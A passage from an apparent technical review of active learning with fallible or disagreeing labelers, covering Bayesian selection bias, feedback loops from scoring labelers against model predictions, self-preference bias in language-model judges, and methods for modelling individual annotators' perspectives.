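The proof also assumes that the starting belief is correct. If the true answer were yes for only 40% of the items and the learner still started from 60%, its average belief would be 54.3% after asking A and 53.0% after asking B. Both labelers move the average in the right direction, but the choice between them now changes it by about one point. An error in the confusion matrices can be much more harmful.

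### MacKay's argument and its weak point

MacKay (1992), in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, argued that choosing one's own data can't bias Bayesian inference. He based this on the likelihood principle, which says that conclusions should depend on how probable each hypothesis makes the data actually received, and not on other data that might have been collected. After A says yes, the learner needs only the probability of that answer if the true label is yes (0.9) and if it is no (0.4). The learner's reason for asking A was the same in both cases, so it cancels out.

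The argument assumes that the learner uses all the data it gathered and has a correct model of how the data arose. MacKay acknowledged that the paper's selection criteria depend on having the right set of hypotheses, which "may prove to be their main weakness".

Suppose the learner knows that A and B are 78% accurate but wrongly assumes that each is 78% accurate on yeses and on noes alike. Several of the models described earlier make this kind of assumption, including GLAD and the item-dependent formula of Yan and colleagues. A "yes" now takes the learner's belief to 84% and a "no" takes it to 30%, whoever gave the answer. The averages are

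$$\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad 0.70 \times 0.842 + 0.30 \times 0.297 &\approx 0.68,\\
\text{B:}\quad 0.46 \times 0.842 + 0.54 \times 0.297 &\approx 0.55.
\end{aligned}$$

The learner has updated by Bayes' rule both times, but its average belief depends on whom it asked.

The damage can be greater if the learner also estimates the share of yeses from the answers, as Dawid and Skene's method does. With the accuracy fixed at 78% for both labels, it looks for the share $r$ that satisfies

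$$0.78\,r + 0.22\,(1-r) = \text{observed share of "yes" answers}.$$

In a large batch, A's observed share of 70% leads to an estimate of 86%, and B's 46% leads to 43%. The estimates are 43 points apart, almost twice the 24-point gap in the raw answers. The learner assumes symmetric errors, which would pull the observed share toward 50%, so it moves its estimate away from 50% to compensate. For A and B, this correction makes the estimates worse.

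MacKay's argument also doesn't cover the usual way of training a neural network, which is to minimise the average loss on the labeled items. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) shows that when the learner picks those items non-uniformly, this average is a biased estimate of the loss on the whole population. According to the paper, almost all work on active learning for neural networks ignored this bias. Weighting the chosen items can correct for how the learner selected them, but it doesn't correct A's false yeses.

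### Rubin's condition for ignoring how the answers were selected

Labelers sometimes refuse to answer, and someone may discard answers after seeing them. We can analyse such gaps using a hypothetical table with a row for each item and a column for each labeler. Each cell holds the answer that the labeler would give for that item, but the learner sees only some of the cells.

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, showed that a Bayesian analysis can ignore the process that left the other cells empty when the missing data are "missing at random" and the parameter of that process is distinct from the parameter of interest. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, found that later writers had used "missing at random" inconsistently. In Rubin's original sense, it means that, given the cells the learner can see, the observed pattern of gaps is equally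 likely whatever the missing cells contain.

The proof that Seaman and colleagues give is short. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown facts about the items and labelers, and $\phi$ for the unknown settings of the process that creates the gaps. Let $L(\theta)$ be the probability of the recorded answers. If the data are missing at random, the probability of the pattern of gaps is some function $g(\phi)$ that doesn't involve the missing answers. If $\theta$ and $\phi$ are also independent in the prior, then

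$$p(\theta, \phi \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; \big[p(\phi)\,g(\phi)\big]\,\big[p(\theta)\,L(\theta)\big].$$

The first bracket doesn't contain $\theta$, so the learner reaches the same conclusions about $\theta$ whether or not it models the gaps.

A routing rule meets the missing-at-random condition if it uses only recorded answers, known prices, visible features of the items and random draws. Even a rule that never asks A again after one "no" meets the condition, because that "no" is recorded.

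The independence condition can fail if a manager who already knows the labelers assigns the work. The assignments themselves are then evidence of skill, since a labeler who receives many difficult items is probably good. A learner that ignores the assignments can reach a different conclusion from one that uses them.

Refusals are a more common way to break the rules. Suppose a "no" requires a written explanation, and B avoids half of these by not answering. Out of 100 items, the learner gets 46 yeses, 27 noes and 27 silences. If it ignores the silences and leaves its belief at 60% for those items, its average belief is

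$$0.46 \times 0.913 + 0.27 \times 0.333 + 0.27 \times 0.60 \approx 0.67.$$

If the learner knows that B stays silent only when B would otherwise say no, it lowers its belief to 33% after each silence, and the average returns to 60%. The learner therefore needs to know what B's silence means as well as B's correct confusion matrix.

Seaman and colleagues stress that, in Rubin's usage, ignorability is a property of the missingness model the analyst assumes, whether or not that model is correct. A learner that assumes refusals are random can therefore satisfy the theorem's conditions even if they are not random in fact. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so some processes that violate them may do no harm.

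Medical studies face the same difficulty when test results are missing for reasons related to the results. In *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Arruda, Chervet and colleagues (2026) simulate the selection process together with the disease, then train a neural network to infer the disease rate from the incomplete data. They tested the method on a study of coronavirus antibodies in Munich, in which later rounds had more missing results. Across 1,000 simulated datasets, the method's estimates were more accurate than the raw counts or a standard weighting method.

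On the real data, the new method gave a lower infection estimate than weighting in the third round (5.96% against 6.70%) and a higher one in the fifth (11.73% against 11.19%). How missing results are handled can therefore raise or lower an estimate, but it is unclear which method was right because the true rates are unknown. A learner could model refusals in a similar way, but it would need a realistic account of why labelers refuse.

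### The same average belief can produce different decisions

If the learner has the correct prior and confusion matrices, uses every answer, and handles refusals properly, its average belief is 60% whichever labeler it asks. But it may eventually have to record a definite label.

If the learner records a yes whenever its belief in yes is above 50%, it records whatever answer the labeler gave. Its belief is 77% after a "yes" from A and 20% after a "no"; for B, the corresponding beliefs are 91% and 33%. The learner therefore records 70% yeses with A and 46% with B. Knowing the confusion matrices makes its beliefs correct, but it records the same labels as if it had taken the answers at face value.

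Other thresholds can change which labeler produces more yeses.

| The learner records a yes if its belief is | Yeses with A | Yeses with B |
|---|---|---|
| Above 30% | 70% | 100% |
| Above 50% | 70% | 46% |
| Above 80% | 0% | 46% |

With a threshold of 30%, the learner's belief is still high enough to record a yes even after B says "no". If the threshold is 80%, A's "yes" doesn't raise the belief enough to record one. A labeler's effect on the record therefore depends on the threshold as well as on whether the labeler tends to say yes, like A, or no, like B.

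Raykar and colleagues' method avoids this by keeping the beliefs themselves as training labels. The average label would then be 0.6 with either labeler. The gap could still return if, for example, a moderation system deletes every post whose score is above 50%.

### The prosecutor who chooses the investigation

Economists have worked out how far someone can exploit this gap between beliefs and decisions. In the main example of *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor wants a conviction, while a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, and must report the full outcome honestly. The judge knows how the investigation works and updates her belief correctly.

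Without an investigation, the judge always acquits, because guilt is less likely than innocence. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three-sevenths of the innocent:

$$P(\text{incriminating}) = 0.3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7} = 0.6, \qquad P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{incriminating}) = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5.$$

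At 50% the judge is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then convicts, as the prosecutor prefers. (A slightly more accurate investigation would persuade her without that assumption.) She convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty. Half of the people she convicts are innocent, as is everyone she acquits. Her average belief in guilt is still $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0 = 30\%$.

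Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the fixed average is the only restriction that Bayes' rule places on the judge's possible beliefs. For any spread of beliefs that averages to the prior, some investigation would produce it. The fixed average also sets the maximum conviction rate. If the judge convicts only when her belief is at least $t$, those cases alone contribute at least $t \times P(\text{convict})$ to her average belief. With a prior of $\mu$ below $t$, this gives

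$$P(\text{convict}) \le \frac{\mu}{t} = \frac{0.3}{0.5} = 0.6.$$

In active learning, the routing rule corresponds to the prosecutor, and the step that records a label corresponds to the judge. The result doesn't require anyone to lie, hide evidence or mislead others about how reliable a witness is. A routing rule could also cause such a shift by accident, if a price or a tie-breaker favored the right labelers.

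Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender, the prosecutor in this example, can gain whenever the decision-maker wouldn't already take the sender's preferred action and small changes in belief around the prior wouldn't alter the decision. In the example with A and B, the learner starts at 60% and would record a yes without asking anyone. A rule that favored yes could therefore get 100% yeses by asking no one, or by asking someone who always says yes.

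A rule that favored no would have to lower the learner's belief in yes from 60% to 50% or less. Since the chance of a no is 40%, the same bound allows at most $0.4/0.5 = 80\%$ noes. The labeler who reaches this maximum says no to every item whose true label is no and to two-thirds of the items whose true label is yes. After a "no" from this labeler, the learner's belief in yes is exactly 50%, which isn't above the threshold, so it records a no.

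This labeler and the one who always says yes are both right on 60% of the items, so a routing rule that compared only accuracy would rank them equally. Yet a perfectly informed Bayesian learner would record yes for 20% of the items with this labeler's answers and for 100% with the other's. With labelers who are 78% accurate, the share recorded as yes ranges from 38% to 82%, the same as for a learner that takes their answers at face value.

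In *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, Alonso and Câmara study senders and decision-makers who start from different beliefs. In that case, only the decision-maker expects its belief to stay the same on average. In the earlier example, the learner believed the share of yeses was 60% when it was actually 40%. Someone who knew the true share could predict that asking either labeler would lower the learner's belief on average, and that asking B would lower it slightly more.

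## What happens when the learner judges labelers by its own predictions

The calculations in the previous section mostly took the labelers' error rates as given. A learner that estimates those rates from its own predictions can end up with a wrong answer and a wrong ranking of the labelers, each of which supports the other. The cycle has four steps:

1. The model predicts "yes" for a group of items.
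2. The learner scores a labeler who says yes as right and one who says no as wrong.
3. The routing rule sends more of these items to the labeler who says yes.
4. The model trains on the new labels and predicts "yes" with more confidence.

Each step is sensible if the prediction is true, but the cycle runs in the same way if it is false.

### Methods that allow the loop

Judging labelers by the model's predictions saves money because the learner doesn't have to pay for a second label on each item. Khetan and Lipton (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, estimate each worker's quality from disagreement with the current model, then retrain the model using those estimates. This works even when every item has only one label. The joint model of Raykar and colleagues also scores labelers partly by the classifier's predictions. Yan and colleagues' learner also chooses whom to ask.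 It picks the labeler it currently rates most reliable for the item and retrains after every answer.

The loop can occur without a classifier. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) describes WAWA, a voting rule that repeatedly reweights labelers by their agreement with the current consensus, which itself depends on those weights.

OLAS, which sends the most uncertain items to the most accurate labelers, needs an accuracy figure for each labeler. Ahadi and colleagues suggest estimating it from gold items where they exist, or from "consistency with the current model predictions" on a held-out validation set. Holding items out prevents the model from matching a labeler merely because it has memorised that labeler's answers. But its predictions on those items still depend on the same labelers' answers to other items.

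Ahadi and colleagues used gold items to fit their own noise function, so their results don't test this suggestion. They argue that later labels can correct early errors in the accuracy estimates, and that the assignments depend mainly on how labelers compare with each other. The first claim holds only if the new labels add evidence that could contradict the model. The second doesn't help much here, because the loop can rank the labelers wrongly. OLAS's cap on each labeler's items per round limits the damage. If the favored labeler can handle only half the batch, the rest has to go to someone else or stay unlabeled.

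### Two labelers who never change their answers

Suppose a batch consists of contested items, on which competent people persistently disagree, and the model can't tell the items apart. Labeler A always says yes and labeler B always says no. Six of the first ten labels are yes.

The model now predicts "yes" for every item, so A always agrees with it and B never does. A greedy rule sends the next 90 items to A, and 96 of the 100 labels are yes. If the first ten labels had been four yes and six no, the rule would have sent the next 90 items to B, and only 4 of the 100 labels would be yes. Changing two of the first ten labels therefore changes the number of yes labels by 92. If the next 90 items were assigned at random, the average number of yes labels would be 51 in the first case and 49 in the second.

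A softer rule asks A with a probability equal to the current share of yes labels, which is 60% for the eleventh item. This process is a Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory. The urn starts with six white balls and four black ones. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats. Over time the share of white balls settles at a value $s$ that varies from run to run:

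$$s \sim \mathrm{Beta}(6,4), \qquad \mathbb{E}[s] = \frac{6}{10}, \qquad \mathrm{SD}(s) = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{11}} \approx 0.15.$$

After 100 labels, the three rules compare as follows.

| Rule for the next 90 items | Yeses if the first ten had 6 | Yeses if the first ten had 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 96 | 4 |
| Ask A with probability equal to the share of yes | 60 on average, standard deviation 14 | 40 on average, standard deviation 14 |
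| Random | 51 on average, standard deviation 5 | 49 on average, standard deviation 5 |

The greedy rule amplifies an early lean, turning 60% into 96% and eventually into almost 100%. The urn doesn't amplify anything on average. If $Y$ of the first $N$ labels are yes, the expected share after one more label is

$$\frac{Y + Y/N}{N+1} = \frac{Y}{N}.$$

A few chance draws near the start largely decide where a run of the urn ends up, because later labels move the share of yeses less. The eleventh label moves it from 60% to either 64% or 55%, while the hundredth moves it by less than one point. About a quarter of runs that start with six yeses and four noes settle on a majority of noes. If the urn started with one yes and one no, every long-run share from 0 to 100% would be equally likely. Once the share looks stable, it is easy to mistake for a fact about the items.

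Many rules fall between these two. Suppose the learner asks each labeler with probability proportional to the square of its share. At 60% yes, it asks A with probability $0.36/(0.36+0.16) \approx 69\%$, and in the long run nearly all the labels come from one labeler. Any rule that asks the leading labeler with a probability above its current share will amplify the lead.

Amplification is worse when the bias comes from the starting model. If the first ten labels came from coin tosses, a greedy learner would be as likely to end up favoring no as yes, and running it again might reveal the problem. A model that already favored yes before anyone labeled anything would push every run toward yes, so repeated runs would appear to confirm that answer.

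### Growing certainty without new labels

A joint model can amplify a lean toward one answer without any new labels. In this example, the model uses the same ten labels, one per item, and gives each labeler a single accuracy for both answers, as the formula of Yan and colleagues does. EM, the alternating procedure described earlier, starts from the classifier's prediction that every item has a 60% chance of being a yes.

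Call this probability $\mu$. The M-step compares the labelers' answers with it and gives A an accuracy of $\mu$ and B an accuracy of $1-\mu$. The E-step then combines those accuracies with the share of yeses, which is also $\mu$. For every item, the result is

$$\frac{\mu_{\text{new}}}{1-\mu_{\text{new}}} = \left(\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}\right)^2.$$

Each round squares the odds of a yes, so the probability goes from 60% to 69%, 84%, 96% and 99.8%. By then the model rates A as almost perfect and B as almost always wrong, so it treats B's four noes as evidence for yes. With the same ten labels but a starting probability of 40%, it would become equally certain of no. If EM started from the labels themselves, it would rate both labelers as perfect, since no item has two answers to compare.

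The model of Raykar and colleagues, which estimates separate accuracy rates for true yeses and true noes, handles this better. Starting from a 60% probability of yes, it estimates that A labels every true yes correctly and every true no incorrectly, while B does the reverse. Neither labeler's answers therefore carry any information, and the probability stays at 60%. Even so, A's expected accuracy is 60% and B's is 40%, so a rule that routes by expected accuracy still asks only A. This does no harm if the learner trains on the probabilities, but if it records A's answers as the labels, the record fills up with yeses as before.

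### When the loop corrects itself

The same cycle can also improve a model, and this is the main argument for judging labelers by it. Suppose the model is right with probability $m$ on a yes-no question, a labeler is right with probability $p$, and they err independently. They agree with probability

$$pm + (1-p)(1-m) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(2p-1)(2m-1).$$

As long as $m$ is above one half, a better labeler gets a higher score. With a model that is right 70% of the time, a 90% accurate labeler scores 66% and a 70% accurate one scores 58%. The order is right, but the gap is 8 points instead of 20. Sending more items to the better labeler improves the model, and once the model reaches 90%, the scores rise to 82% and 66%, which makes the labelers easier to tell apart.

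With a model that is right only 40% of the time, the scores are 42% and 46%, so the learner ranks the weaker labeler higher. Whether this happens depends on the model's accuracy on the items in question. A model that is 90% accurate overall can still be wrong on most items of one unusual type. A method that estimates expertise separately for each type would then downgrade good labelers on the items where their labels would help the model most.

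Shared errors can also reverse the ranking, as they did with other scoring standards, and even a few are enough. Suppose the model is again right 70% of the time, and the 70% accurate labeler gives the model's answer on a fifth of the items and answers independently on the rest. That labeler is still 70% accurate but now scores 66.4%, slightly more than the 90% accurate labeler's 66%.

Items whose true labels can be checked let the learner judge labelers without relying on its own predictions, but contested items have no such labels. Having labelers answer the same items can also help. If A and B had answered the same ten items, they would have disagreed on all ten, showing that they couldn't both be reliable. The learner would still need more labelers, who err independently and do better than chance, to tell which of the two was right.

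Yan and colleagues tested their joint model on 1,000 sentences from scientific papers, each labeled by five people. The learner started with 300 training sentences, chose up to 300 more, and was tested on the other 400. On all three labeling tasks, choosing sentences and labelers with the joint model gave more accurate classifiers than taking the majority vote of all the labelers. The method also did best on three standard datasets with five simulated labelers. Each simulated labeler was always right on one cluster of items and wrong 35% of the time on the rest.

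A simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) measured the benefit of modeling labelers' errors, although it combined labels without a classifier. Twelve simulated labelers, two of them adversarial, missed true positives more often than they raised false alarms. Dawid and Skene's method recovered 8.7 to 10.8 percentage points more of the true labels than majority vote did. A vote weighted by a single reliability score per labeler gained at most 1.6 points. In a separate test with no adversarial labelers and no lean toward either class, Dawid and Skene's advantage fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 points. Estimating the two error rates separately was therefore useful when errors leaned toward one class, which is also when steering is a danger.

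### Language models score similar models higher

When the labelers are language models, shared errors are normal, and several studies have measured what happens when one model scores another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge the answers of 39 others to 8,707 hard questions. The judges marked each written answer right or wrong without seeing the correct one. The researchers also gave every model the same questions in multiple-choice form, to measure its accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Their similarity measure is

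$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Two models that are each 70% accurate on four-option questions would agree 52% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 76% of the time, $\kappa_p$ is 0.5.

Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since accurate models resemble good judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine judges and was still statistically significant for each.

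In one of their examples, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its own family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. If a learner built on that judge chose labelers by its own scores, it would pick the weaker one.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* ran a test closer to agreement scoring, using one model's answers as the key for marking others. Models less accurate than the key model tended to score too high, especially if they came from the same company, and more accurate models scored too low. Such a key counts shared mistakes as correct, and these were common. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with one-third by chance.

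These numbers can greatly understate the difference between a good labeler and a poor one. Suppose the key model is 80% accurate. A perfect labeler agrees with it on 80% of questions, so it scores 80%. Now suppose another labeler is 60% accurate and is right only on questions the key model also gets right. When both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This labeler scores $0.60 + 0.20 \times 0.60 = 72\%$, so a 40-point gap in accuracy becomes an 8-point gap in scores.

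### Judges that favor their own answers

A model judging its own answers is the extreme case of similarity. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. The study compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, to account for the answer's quality.

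All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked its own answers about 1.7 on average, while the other models ranked them about 4.7. Showing which model wrote each answer reduced the average effect by only 0.09 places, so the effect probably comes from the answers' content and style. The effect was roughly half as large in simulated consultations with patients. Doctors hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so the study doesn't show whether a model's ranking of its own answers was more accurate than the other models' rankings.

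Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used tasks whose answers a program can check. They measured how often each judge passed work that had failed the check, and divided the rate for its own work by the rate for unrelated models' work. On programming problems, eight of the 12 judges had a ratio significantly above 1. GPT-5's ratio was about 20, though 97% of its verdicts were correct. On an instruction-following test, only two judges had a significant bias. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias on that test but did not remove it.

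*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest challenge to such findings. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, so it may vote for its own wrong answer out of confusion rather than self-preference. To control for this, the researchers replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how much the vote changed. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this control.

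Results vary widely around the average. On general knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-72B favored its own wrong answers over other models' wrong answers by 19 points, while for Llama-3.1-8B the difference was 0.3 points. On news summaries, GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for inferior ones from other sources. A judge that accepts mistakes at the same rate from every model adds errors to the labels but doesn't bias them toward any particular model. Steering depends on how much more often the judge accepts its own mistakes than those of others.

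Confusion can't explain the largest effects that Ansari and colleagues found. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would put its own at 4.5 on average. That could explain why Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers slightly higher than the other models did, since the others placed them at about 7. But random ranking would have moved GPT-5.6 Sol's answers by only about 0.2 places, not 2.94. The two studies also tested different generations of models on different tasks, so they don't directly contradict each other.

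### From scores to training data

These experiments measure individual steps of the loop. None of them let a model choose its labelers by agreement and then retrain on their answers, so it is unknown how fast the loop would run or how far it would go. Goel and colleagues tested the training step with labelers they had assigned, training three larger language models on labels from four smaller ones across 15 tasks. The larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5% on average, and they gained more on tasks where they differed more from their labeler. The correlation between similarity and improvement was $-0.85$, or $-0.35$ after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

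Some of that gain came from knowledge that the labeler had and the larger model lacked. Goel and colleagues looked at test questions that the small labeler got right but that the larger model got wrong even after training on correct answers. When the larger model trained on the small model's labels instead, it got 42% of these questions right. A routing rule that prefers labelers who agree with the learner would tend to pass over the ones with the most to teach it. (The study found a correlation, and Goel and colleagues say it doesn't establish cause.)

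Adding more model judges may not give a learner much choice. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of judge, and found that the two types made many of the same errors. Language models repeated nearly all the confident mistakes of one decision model, and passing cases from one judge to another brought only small gains. Shared errors can also make chance differences look real. Hossain and colleagues found that up to 28% of their comparisons between systems had a significant winner only if they ignored the judges' shared errors. A learner that ranks labelers by such a panel's verdicts could therefore favor one because of a chance difference.

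## Labelers who disagree because their views differ

Most of the methods described so far assume that every item has a true label, even if nobody knows it. That assumption is doubtful when labelers judge whether a joke is offensive or which of two chatbot replies is better. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) lists three sources of disagreement: poor work or unclear instructions, ambiguous text, and differing perspectives. For example, someone may call a joke offensive because they clicked the wrong button, because the joke can be read in two ways, or because they belong to the group it mocks. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) calls plausible differences "human label variation" and separates them from errors such as slips of attention.

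### Accuracy without a true label

Accuracy has no meaning for an item without a true label. A learner can still score a labeler by comparing their answers with the majority's, but that score measures conformity.

*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* points out that even research on fallible labelers with different prices assumes that each item has one true label. Without that assumption, a label can be a set of proportions, such as 70% yes and 30% no, and researchers have to reconsider how the learner chooses what to ask and whom to ask.

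Uncertainty sampling does not work as intended when labelers' views differ. If people split 70/30 on an item, a perfect model predicts 70/30. The learner will keep choosing that item over one with a predicted split of 90/10, even if it has nothing left to learn about the first and is wrong about the second. One remedy the paper describes is to train a model to predict how much labelers will disagree, then pick the items where that prediction differs most from the main model's uncertainty. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) addresses the first step, predicting disagreement about which values support an argument without modeling particular labelers.

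### How agreement scores remove a minority

Suppose 100 labelers judge whether jokes are acceptable to publish. On contested jokes, the same 70 people always answer yes and the other 30 always answer no. The majority label is then always yes, so yes-labelers agree with it 100% of the time and no-labelers 0%. Measuring agreement with a randomly chosen colleague instead gives 70% and 29%, which ranks the two groups in the same order. If only the top half of the ranking is asked, all 50 are yes-labelers and every recorded label on these jokes is yes. Even dropping only the bottom tenth raises the share of yes-labelers from 70% to 78%.

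The ranking can also put careless people above careful ones. Say a yes-labeler is right on 90% of the uncontested jokes and a no-labeler on 95%. If one joke in five is contested, their scores are

$$0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.92, \qquad 0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.76.$$

The less careful labeler comes out ahead whenever more than about 5% of the jokes are contested.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens to real people. It used two datasets in which earlier checks had identified spammers, people who answered without doing the task properly. In DICES-350, 123 people rated 350 items for harmful language, and 19 of them were spammers. In a survey about crowd work, 207 people answered 16 questions, and 40 of them were spammers. The study ranked the labelers by three standard scores and removed those at the bottom.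 The first score was average agreement with other labelers, corrected for chance. The second, CrowdTruth, also uses agreement but allows for ambiguous items. The third, MACE, estimates each person's probability of giving the true answer.

On the survey, no cutoff classified people more accurately than removing nobody. Removing a spammer adds one correct classification and removing anyone else subtracts one, so at least half of the people removed at each cutoff must have been genuine. On DICES-350, MACE and the agreement score did better than removing nobody only when they removed fewer than 10% of the labelers. Beyond about 5%, all three methods moved the average labels away from those of the genuine labelers. A top-half rule removes 50% of labelers, which is far above both limits.

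Only two of the 22 datasets considered still had usable records of spammers, so the evidence is limited to those two, and the people who identified the spammers may have misjudged some of them. But the result fits other recent work. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found in a case study that disagreement came largely from stable tendencies of individual labelers and from pairs of labelers who consistently agreed or disagreed. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested models designed to predict how different individuals will rate a text. Even these models were generally better at predicting people who tended to agree with others.

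### The majority, the full distribution or a named group

Whether the top-half rule is a mistake depends on what the labels are for. Suppose 20 of the 100 labelers belong to the group the jokes mock, and 15 of those 20 are no-labelers. Three targets are then reasonable, and each needs a different routing rule.

| Target | Whom to ask | Share of "yes" labels recorded |
|---|---|---|
| The majority answer | Labelers who usually match the majority | 100% |
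| The full distribution of answers | Labelers drawn at random from the relevant population | 70% on average |
| The answers of the group mocked | Members of that group only | 25% on average |

For the first target, routing by consensus is correct and needs few labels. One labeler known to answer yes gives the majority answer every time, while a majority of five randomly chosen labelers gives it only 84% of the time. However, the scores have to come from a pool that resembles the population, or they will identify only the majority on a crowdsourcing platform.

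Random choice suits the second target. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) notes that training on one randomly chosen labeler's answer per item gives an unbiased estimate of the model's expected loss over all the labelers available for that item. Finding the split on a single item takes many more answers. If 70% of labelers would give one answer, an estimate of that share from five random labelers has a 95% margin of error of about 40 points either way, and reducing the margin to 10 points takes 81 labelers. If the learner already knew who was in each camp, it could ask one person from each and weight their answers 70/30.

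For the third target, the designer has to know who belongs to the group and score its members against one another, because scores based on the whole pool would rank 15 of its 20 members at the bottom. The group is also divided, so the designer has to decide whether to record its majority answer of no or its 25/75 split.

Collecting more labels won't determine which target is right, because all three correctly describe the same 100 people. The system's designer has to choose one before a learner can separate good labelers from bad ones.

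### A separate output for each labeler

Two studies from 2023 and 2024 built active learning methods for tasks of this kind. Wang and Plank (2023), in *ACTOR*, gave a BERT model a separate output for each labeler, all sharing the same underlying layers. The output for labeler $a$ predicts the probability $p_a(y \mid x)$ that this person will give text $x$ the label $y$. One of their selection rules picks the pair of text and labeler with the highest entropy:

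$$(x^*, a^*) = \arg\max_{x,\,a} \; -\sum_y p_a(y \mid x)\,\log p_a(y \mid x).$$

One rule picks the labeler whose answer is hardest for the model to predict, whereas a reliability-based rule picks the labeler most likely to give the expected answer. Another rule combines all the outputs into one prediction for the group, picks the text with the highest group entropy, and asks every available labeler about it.

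Wang and Plank tested five rules on two hate speech datasets. One had 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration, each labeled by the same six people. The other had 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labeled by at least three of 18 people. For comparison, they trained models with a single output, either on majority votes or on the individual labels.

The model with separate outputs predicted the majority label about as well as the best single-output model and was much better at predicting which texts people would disagree about. Its scores leveled off after about 30% of the labels. In one example, its F1 score at that point was 0.523, which is 94% of the 0.558 it reached with all the labels.

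The evidence for choosing individual labelers is weaker. Wang and Plank recommend group entropy, which asks everyone, because it worked fairly well on both datasets. The rule that picks one labeler at a time did well only on the Gab posts. On the Brexit tweets, random selection was slightly better than group entropy at predicting disagreement. The experiments also reused existing labels instead of asking people for new ones. The method needs the same labelers to stay available long enough for the model to learn their habits.

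### Choosing labelers for diversity

van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, took their aim from the philosopher John Rawls, who judged a society by how well it treats its worst-off members. They wanted majority and minority views to count equally, and compared four ways of choosing one labeler for each selected text:

- Random choice.
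- Label minority, which finds the label with the fewest examples so far and asks the person who has used it most.
- Semantic diversity, which asks the person whose earlier texts were least like this one.
- Representation diversity, which asks the person whose record of texts and labels differs most from those of the other available labelers.

In the jokes example, the label-minority rule would keep switching between the two camps and record about 50% yes. This gives the two views equal weight, but it is a poor estimate of a 70/30 split.

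The differences were largest on the DICES corpus, in which people judged whether a chatbot's replies were safe. It has 990 conversations and 172 labelers, and each conversation has 73 labels on average. The table shows results with uncertainty sampling, averaged over three runs. The distances are Jensen-Shannon divergences, which are zero when a predicted distribution matches the real one. The last column covers the 10% of labelers whose answers the model predicted worst.

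| Labelers chosen by | Labels saved | Distance from all answers | Distance for the worst-predicted 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 36.8% | 0.100 | 0.453 |
| Label minority | 32.7% | 0.101 | 0.450 |
| Semantic diversity | 38.2% | 0.098 | 0.447 |
| Representation diversity | 30.0% | 0.142 | 0.370 |
| Asking everyone about each text | 0.1% | 0.110 | 0.427 |
| Training on the full dataset | none | 0.105 | 0.479 |

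van der Meer and colleagues conclude that choosing labelers can save up to about 40% of the budget. Random choice saved almost as much as the best rule, so most of the saving seems to come from buying one label at a time instead of 73. Semantic diversity did predict the majority label better than random choice, with an F1 score of 0.631 against 0.532.

Representation diversity worked best for dissenting labelers but worst for matching the overall distribution. By the end, only 17% of conversations under this rule had about the same amount of disagreement in the collected labels as in the full set, compared with 64% under random choice. The label-minority and representation-diversity rules captured disagreement sooner than the others but later overstated it. This is to be expected when a rule designed for equal weight is judged by how well it reproduces the actual proportions.

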